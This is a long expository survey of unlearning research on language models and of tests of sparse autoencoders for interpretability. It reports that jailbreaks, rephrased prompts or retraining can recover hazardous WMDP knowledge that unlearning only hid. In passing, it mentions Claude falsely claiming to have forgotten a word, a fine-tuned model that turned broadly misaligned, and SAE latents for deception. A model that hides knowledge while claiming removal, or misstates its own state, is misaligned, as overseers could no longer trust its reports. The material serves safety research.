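The trained model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". On seven standard benchmarks, its accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content, though they expected the method to have limitations with other material, such as textbooks. They also published the model, which made their claim easy to check.

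*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated the unlearned model four months later. The original evaluation had used a score called Familiarity, for which GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages from 0 to 3 for details that reveal knowledge of the books. A grade of 3 earned one point, a grade of 2 earned 0.2 and lower grades earned nothing. The unlearned model averaged 0.09, 77% below the original model's average.

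Training had made the unlearned model avoid the words that raise this score, so Lynch and colleagues wrote a trivia quiz of 1,239 questions with GPT-4's help. When the models only had to choose between answers A and B, without writing any words from the books, most of the gap between the unlearned model and the original disappeared. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model even did better than the original.

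The team also trained linear probes on both models' activations. On easy questions, the probes recovered the right answer equally well from both models, and on hard questions the gap was fairly small. The wrong options in the easy questions were less plausible, so a probe might have ruled some of them out without any knowledge of the books, which makes the quiz results better evidence. Contrast-consistent search gave similar results for the two models on easy questions, but was less stable across the unlearned model's layers.

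Some of the forgetting held up in testing. The unlearned model's Familiarity stayed below the original's in every test, including those with Spanish and Russian prompts. It was also lower than that of an ordinary Llama 2 model told to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking "Who is Harry Potter?" in Russian easily produced correct facts. A direct question may be a harder test of forgetting than a passage to continue.

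These results overturn the claim that training had erased what the model knew about the books. The training made the model much less likely to write about them when continuing a story, and it also lowered the model's Familiarity scores on related subjects such as English mythology. None of the 17 earlier studies that Lynch and colleagues surveyed had tried jailbreaks, and only one had tested whether further training brought the knowledge back.

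A model can seem to have forgotten the Harry Potter books without further training. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested simple prompts and filters on the same task. In one example, a Llama 2 chat model was asked to name Hermione's time-travel device and gave a reply beginning "Ah, a magical device that allows time travel? \*blinks innocently\*", which the paper lists as correct unlearning.

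### Dangerous knowledge and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) focused on knowledge that could do serious harm. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with collections of text for a model to forget or retain. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that the benchmark is a proxy for actual harmful knowledge and capabilities.

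Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations in some of the model's layers, and training minimises a penalty with two parts:

total penalty = forget penalty + α · retain penalty

The forget penalty pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their normal values, while the retain penalty keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original model's. A larger α protects ordinary abilities better but weakens the unlearning.

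A probe like the one Lynch and colleagues used would have made RMU look successful. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks can still extract the information. RMU disrupts the activations a probe reads, but the weights may still contain what the model needs to answer.

Other researchers soon reached similar conclusions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and an earlier method, and found that changing the prompts raised accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material. Further training on harmless data also undid the unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that a broader 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues found unlearning about as easy to defeat as ordinary safety training, because both mostly obscured the knowledge.

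### Testing with facts that nobody could guess

Further training is a natural way to test unlearning, but the results can be hard to interpret. When Lynch and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on excerpts from the books, its Familiarity score rose almost to the original model's usual level. The model might have recovered old knowledge or learned some of the material again from the excerpts.

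In a study at Redwood Research, Deeb and Roger found a way to separate these explanations. They chose facts that are almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, then trained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. The model could hardly infer the rest from the facts it was trained on, so if its accuracy on them rises, they must still have been in the weights.

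They compared the result with the original model after the same training:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the untrained facts / original model's accuracy on them

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 72%, the recovery rate is 0.72/0.80 = 90%.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and reversed training modified to preserve other knowledge. The facts to be unlearned came from the list of years, a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other topics fell by no more than 5%. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other topics fell to 25%, most of the forgotten years were still recoverable.

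The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because it gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would still score 25% and have a recovery rate of 31%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 70.4%, so it would still have recovered about 83% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, or (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25).

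Deeb and Roger also used a null model to check that the training in their test wasn't teaching the answers. They invented pairs of names and birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and trained it on some of the pairs. Its accuracy on the others never exceeded 31.2%, not far above chance. To check that the test could detect hidden facts, they stored invented birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then changed only the second half until accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. The facts must still have been in the unchanged first half, and the test brought accuracy back up to 83%.

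However, when Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays shortly before unlearning them, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, while RMU's was still high. Researchers often test unlearning on newly taught facts because they can control exactly what the model has seen. Such tests may make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

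A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some of the facts might not recover the others. The test also can't easily measure whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming, because examples of a skill are rarely independent of each other.

### What neurons revealed about 23 unlearned models

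In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly released models that other teams had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge. The study, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports a wider argument that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

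According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study used 1,987 questions to test 23 models that had been through unlearning. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

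A model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would probably also rank some right answers first, because wording or general knowledge can reveal an answer. The evidence from inside the models is harder to explain by such clues, and it suggests two ways of hiding knowledge.

In some models, cybersecurity text works like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain inputs. The text disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, including those produced by reversed training, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers and then disappears near the output. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method.

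The researchers tested these explanations by intervening in the models. In several models, restoring only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. With two other methods, unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Cancelling this shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

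These experiments test whether the information is still in the model. A single shift shared by all the questions can't contain hundreds of separate answers, so the answers must have come from the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can produce an answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That would be a good reason to doubt the results if they were used to explain how the model normally works.

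Microsoft returned to the subject a week later in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), which reports that a model can appear to have forgotten something on standard tests but still seem to remember it when given different questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten facts were recovered in up to 84.3% of tests.

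Researchers still use the old scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper on a new method, measures the method's success on dangerous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, and reports beating RMU on both. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks achieves, which better indicates what a determined user could get from the model.

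Even stricter tests may not produce a single ranking of unlearning methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that disrupt activations, such as RMU, hold up better against later training on unrelated material, while methods derived from reversed training hold up better against later training on the forgotten subject. The paper also recommends testing models by having them answer in their own words, because multiple-choice scores can miss damage to their other abilities.

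### When hiding knowledge is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal. A developer might only need to make dangerous information hard enough to reach. Someone using a chatbot through a company's website can't retrain it or adjust its neurons, and a casual user may give up after a few wrong answers. A method that hides knowledge could be useful for that purpose even if it fails every test of removal.

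Hiding knowledge offers much less protection when a company releases a model's weights, since anyone can then train the model further. Even if the model stays on the company's own servers, the developer has to know how well the hiding holds up against jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger argue that people tend to overestimate how well it does, because nobody can try every jailbreak. They ask researchers to say whether a new method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to reach. Doing so would prevent much of the confusion.

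Another option is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical in 2024 because of the amount of text involved, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports good results from filtering out single words or pieces of words instead of whole documents. On the unwanted subject, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters performed about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering was also ten times as resistant as a leading unlearning method to later training meant to restore the ability.

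This is stronger evidence than a low test score. Filtering also worked better as the researchers used more computing power. But a model with 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a model may need some dangerous knowledge to recognise a dangerous request and refuse it.

Anthropic and AE Studio are developing GRAM, a method that keeps knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses separate from the rest of a model. It adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one for each subject. Only the group assigned to a subject learns from text on that subject, so developers can later remove that group and leave the rest of the model in place. The results are preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

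## Sparse autoencoders: the promise and the practical tests

A complete list of the concepts a model uses would help with most of the problems described so far. Researchers could look for a concept of lying without labelling any lies, or check whether knowledge of cybersecurity remained after unlearning. From 2023, many interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would eventually produce such a list. SAEs yielded millions of units, some with clear labels and striking effects on a model's behaviour. But when two teams tested SAEs on practical classification tasks in 2025, simpler methods nearly always did at least as well.

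### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with two layers, which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. The first layer, the encoder, turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training. Any negative result becomes zero, which means that the latent is inactive. Each latent also has a direction dᵢ of length 1. The second layer, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can:

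x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the average of this loss over billions of examples:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, which keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose x has two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single latent. Reducing that latent from 5 to 4.95 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but lowers the total to 0.4975, with an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495. An SAE therefore usually loses some of the information in the activations.

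The superposition hypothesis suggests why sparse autoencoders might recover concepts. If a model represents each concept as a direction, and any one text involves only a few concepts, then the sparsest description of the model's activations should use only those concepts' directions. But the loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Usually a person or a language model labels a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, the same procedure that had made one of BERT's neurons look like a song neuron.

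### From a toy model to Claude and GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

One of its latents seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which this latent was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. When the researchers fixed such latents at a high value, the model wrote text that matched their labels.

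Because top examples can mislead, Bricken and colleagues drew texts from the whole range of a latent's activity. A member of the team rated the interpretability of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the rater couldn't guess what a typical neuron represented. As a null model, the team trained an SAE on a network with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to just one word or word piece, and the team could make little sense of the others. Later tests with random networks gave less reassuring results.

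The team wrote that they had searched at length for a measure of success they trusted more than human judgement, and had not found one. They also found that the list of concepts depended on how many latents they allowed. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded to base64 that encoded readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. This was an impressive discovery, but it raised the question of which list, if any, matched the concepts the model used. Bricken and colleagues allowed that there might be no correct number of concepts.

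They did think much of what remained was an engineering problem. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked on that problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million words and word pieces, which left roughly 12 million in use.

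The most famous latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to say it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise anyone who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

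The demonstration showed that the direction could control the model's output, but it revealed little about what Claude does in ordinary use because the direction was set to ten times its normal maximum. Another experiment by Templeton and colleagues gives better evidence about ordinary use. They asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off one latent at a time. The latents with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", included ones for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles and California. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California latent had little effect. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less tidy results.

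They also found latents for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, though a model of this kind can't do that. When they raised a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

Templeton and colleagues hoped that developers might one day use such latents to tell reliably whether a model was deceiving them, but they said they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety. OpenAI followed in June 2024 with SAEs for GPT-4, the largest of which had 16 million latents.

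Many people hoped to use sparse autoencoders to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous. Sam Marks, who worked with Max Tegmark on the truth probe described earlier, calls this plan "enumerative safety". It would require a nearly complete list and accurate labels, because a dangerous concept could otherwise be missing or mislabeled.

### Casper's predictions

On 5 May 2024, 16 days before Anthropic published the Claude results, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve and gave each a probability. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that the paper had fulfilled three of them, the only three Casper had considered more likely than not.

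Casper also computed a score. For a prediction with probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it fulfilled the prediction and lost p points if it did not. The total is therefore the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − Σp = −0.74

The probabilities must have added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of Casper's expectations by less than one prediction. The score matters less than which predictions failed, and one of those was that Anthropic would use an SAE to find and remove a harmful behaviour competitively with other methods.

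Casper thought SAEs were worth studying but objected that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples without testing them against baselines. The paper also didn't mention work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on how top examples can mislead, although its methods seemed vulnerable to the same problem. Casper began to suspect that the research served Anthropic's public image more than practical safety, and partly blamed Anthropic's publicity for a claim to policymakers that interpretability had been solved. Commenters thought this was unfair, pointing out that Anthropic had been open about the limitations and that an investment firm had made the claim.

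One commenter noted that a latent used as an alarm would need to be more active on more relevant text, yet some sentences clearly about dangerous AI barely activated the latent for that subject. Templeton and colleagues had also found it hard to measure how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of SAEs with baselines. They had invested heavily in SAEs and reasoned that SAEs should already be useful for something if they would eventually help with ambitious goals. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, including those that contain jailbreaks.

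The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a harmful request contained. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

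They compared two kinds of classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model. The dense probe was an ordinary linear probe that could use all the activations, and the sparse probe could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They did not expect it to do better on familiar prompts, because a dense probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while an SAE learns its latents without labels.

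They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Failed to fit the training set | Worse than the dense probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
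| Dense probe on the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on the activations | 0.048 lower |
| Dense probe on the chat-trained SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on the activations | 0.039 lower |

Compared with the dense probe, the sparse probes did worst in the situation where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe. But the dense probe was almost perfect and took less compute, so there was little reason to use an SAE for this task.

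Smith and colleagues considered whether their SAEs were poor. The original SAEs had been trained on general text, which might contain few chatbot conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results, as did several variations on the further training.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in another way. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts very well, because the harmful prompts were instructions and all the questions were in the harmless set. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main test. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks and then failed on new prompts.

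The team could not tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case sparse probes would do poorly even with a perfect SAE. The SAE might have missed the relevant concepts or represented them badly. It might also have represented the accidental patterns just as clearly as the real ones, so that a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment.

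### More datasets and stronger baselines

A single task could have been an unlucky choice. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports results on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. One involves deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first.

For each dataset, the researchers trained five standard classifiers on the model's activations, chose the best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. Any increase in the test score is what someone would gain by adding SAEs to their existing methods.

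With plenty of good data, they expected no gain, because an SAE loses information. They therefore looked for an advantage in four harder situations:

| Difficulty | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped |
| Changed data | Test examples of a different kind from the training examples |

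SAE probes gave no advantage in any of them. The team ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and confirmed the core results on two other models. Newer SAE designs did not perform statistically significantly better than older ones, although they reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity. Developers had been using reconstruction accuracy as a proxy for progress, and it had improved without a matching improvement in usefulness.

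Kantamneni and colleagues openly describe how easily they could have reported a success. SAE probes first seemed to beat other methods on some datasets with many wrong labels, but only because the team had compared each method's best score on the test data. When they used validation data to choose a method beforehand, they couldn't reliably pick the one that would do best on the test data.

Another apparent success came from using whole texts. The usual probes read activations only at the last word. When the team gave SAE probes each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, they won 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%. But the baseline still read only the last word. Against a probe that could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. An earlier Anthropic study that used the same technique to detect biological misuse had found a slight advantage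 for SAEs. The team wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win, so it is less likely that they chose the stronger baseline out of hostility.

SAEs did no better in tests of control. Their most memorable demonstration was steering, but the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, found that prompting a model changed its output more effectively than SAE latents did. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on unlearning, and an Apollo Research experiment in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Smith's team knew of some cases where SAEs beat baselines, but mostly on narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as recognising a certain type of computer code.

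### Was probing the wrong test?

Marks disagreed with Google DeepMind's reading of its results in an exchange on X with Neel Nanda, a member of the team. Nanda argued that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better on new kinds of prompt. Marks replied that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not have helped. Marks thought the experiment tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That idea could be false however good the SAE was.

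A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a probe on a perfect SAE could still do worse than a dense probe. A model might have no concept of harmful intent, only a slightly different one, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent, that matches it on 98% of prompts. A perfect SAE would have a latent for the model's concept, and a probe on that latent would get the other 2% wrong. A dense probe could combine many other directions to match the human labels. The commenter added that interpretability researchers should care about the concepts the model really has.

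A commenter on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues raised a related problem. The study used the same layer of the model for every task, although the concept needed for a task might be easier to find in another layer. Using a single layer would probably hurt a sparse probe more than one that can combine many weak signals. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted that it made much difference.

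Nanda replied to Marks that the experiment was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Other practical tests had also failed, and researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts and latents that fail to activate when they should. The few successes looked contrived or involved discovering something. Nanda would have accepted a result slightly worse than the dense probe's, but thought the gap was so large that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. If the case for SAEs depends on their being useful, then failing at a useful task counts against them, whatever the reason.

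Marks is right that the sparse probes can't distinguish a faulty SAE from a model whose concepts differ from people's. But the objection doesn't apply to the dense probes on reconstructed activations. Those probes could use everything the SAE preserved, and they still did worse on new prompts than probes on the original activations, by about 0.04 to 0.05. So the SAEs had lost some information about harmful intent, but too little to explain why a single latent did so badly.

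Marks also thought the result should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole. A dense probe used only as a classifier requires no understanding of the model, so its success shows that researchers can sometimes manage without such understanding. Marks wanted tests in which people use what they know about the latents. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues had a classifier that wrongly relied on gender. They identified the latents related to gender and removed their influence, without labelled data that separated gender from the intended task.

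This is a more promising use, because a supervised probe would require the data that was missing. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed, but said that harder versions might leave few alternatives to interpretability. A reader doubted that these harder versions would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

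The two sides agreed on much. Marks had never relied on SAEs for a complete and accurate account of a model, and thought that those who had should change their minds. The tests leave little support for the original hope that SAEs could provide such an account, but they are much weaker evidence against using SAEs to get a rough first impression of what a model represents.

### Where SAEs are still useful

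Most of the remaining uses involve finding things researchers didn't know to look for. Smith and colleagues wrote that with only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks unless they had read the data by hand. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. In another dataset, meant for telling human writing from AI writing, latents showed that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often.

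Even here, a simpler method exposed the same faults. Nanda suggested checking which words in ordinary text most strongly activated a standard probe. This took more effort than looking up latents on Neuronpedia, a website that displays them with labels and examples, and it might miss a fault that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data. For somebody with limited time, the SAE could still be the better tool.

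Researchers also use SAEs to audit models, looking for hidden aims or the causes of bad behaviour. Marks's team used them in an exercise where investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model. Searching text by meaning, without looking inside the model, later proved a good baseline for that exercise too.

OpenAI was still using SAEs for this kind of work in December 2025. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and looked for latents that made the bad answers more likely.

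Their SAEs typically have 2 million latents, far too many to switch off one at a time. They therefore estimated each latent's effect on an answer from its direction d:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the model's activations, ā is their average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is higher when the answer is less likely, so the first factor, including its minus sign, is large if moving along d would make the answer more likely. The second is large if the activations already lie unusually far along d, and δ is the product of the two. The researchers subtracted the average δ for good answers from the average for bad ones and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences. Some saliency maps use a similar calculation on pixels, but the researchers could average their results over many prompts and then test them by steering.

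When they repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs, the same latent ranked first again. It was most active on heated political writing, and the words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering a well-behaved model with this latent increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%, the largest effects among the latents they tested.

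The SAE produced a useful hypothesis, since few people would have guessed that a taste for provocation connected these two problems. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their method with another way of choosing latents and with the typical effect of random latents. They did not compare it with a direction computed without an SAE, such as the difference between the average activations for bad and good answers, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributed to the steering.

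## Sparse autoencoder scores that random features could match

Developers trying to improve sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly compare them with one another on a small set of standard scores. In 2025 and 2026, several teams checked these scores using null models, which were SAEs trained on networks that had learned nothing or SAEs with some of their own parts fixed at random. These often scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs.

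### Four ways to score an SAE

Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the activations:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

As before, x and x̂ are the original and rebuilt activations, and x̄ is the average of x over many texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The score does not depend on how the SAE rebuilds the activations. In the earlier example, an SAE could rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from one latent or from two, and it would score 1 either way.

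Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version, in which GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the texts that most activate a latent and writes a short description. A second copy uses only this description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. A latent that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe and will score well, even if the model being studied has learned nothing about files.

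Sparse probing tests whether single latents match familiar concepts. Researchers find the latents whose activity differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and train a classifier on the top one or the top few. But an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so some will match a concept by chance.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can control the model's output. In the RAVEL benchmark, researchers take the activations for "Paris" and replace some latents' values with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The procedure learns which latents to replace, so it may find a combination that works even if no latent stands for a country. Makelov and colleagues had already shown that an intervention can succeed without revealing how the model normally works.

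### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these scores much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had entirely random weights, while another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the model. As a control, they also fed the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so "cat" was represented differently each time.

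In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar between the two versions. An SAE can therefore get a high interpretability score if each word consistently gives it the same input, whether or not the model has learned anything.

The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each one, using the entropy

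H = −Σ πᵥ ln πᵥ

where πᵥ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on word v. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, because the meaningless control also had high entropy.

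Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring was at fault. Single-word latents are the easiest to describe, so an average over all latents can hide the more interesting ones in a trained model. The interpretability scores of Bricken and colleagues had also distinguished their trained network from the randomised one. Those networks had only one layer, though, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random networks when the models were small. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues dispute only that a high average score shows that SAEs have captured something a model learned, not that SAEs can capture it.

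They suggest two reasons why a random network gives an SAE so much to find. The first is that language is already sparse, since any passage uses only a few of the possible words and ideas, and random layers preserve this. Suppose a few active features z produce the input x = Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to separate them.

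The second possible reason is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and found that the outputs were fairly easy to describe with a few latents, even when the inputs were pure noise. They did not determine which explanation matters more for language models. If the first is right, an SAE on a random network may describe the activations correctly, but the structure it describes comes from the text.

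### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations, whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 directions drawn from a set of 3,200. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and set them to use about 20 at a time, matching numbers that people training SAEs on real activations can't know. They then compared each true direction with the closest latent's direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

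In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining 67% of the variance.

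Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the team built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn:

- The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes. The SAE still learns when to activate each latent.
- The frozen encoder uses random weights to decide which inputs activate a latent. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the latents' directions.
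- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

In the team's headline comparison, baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table shows the other scores for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

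| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
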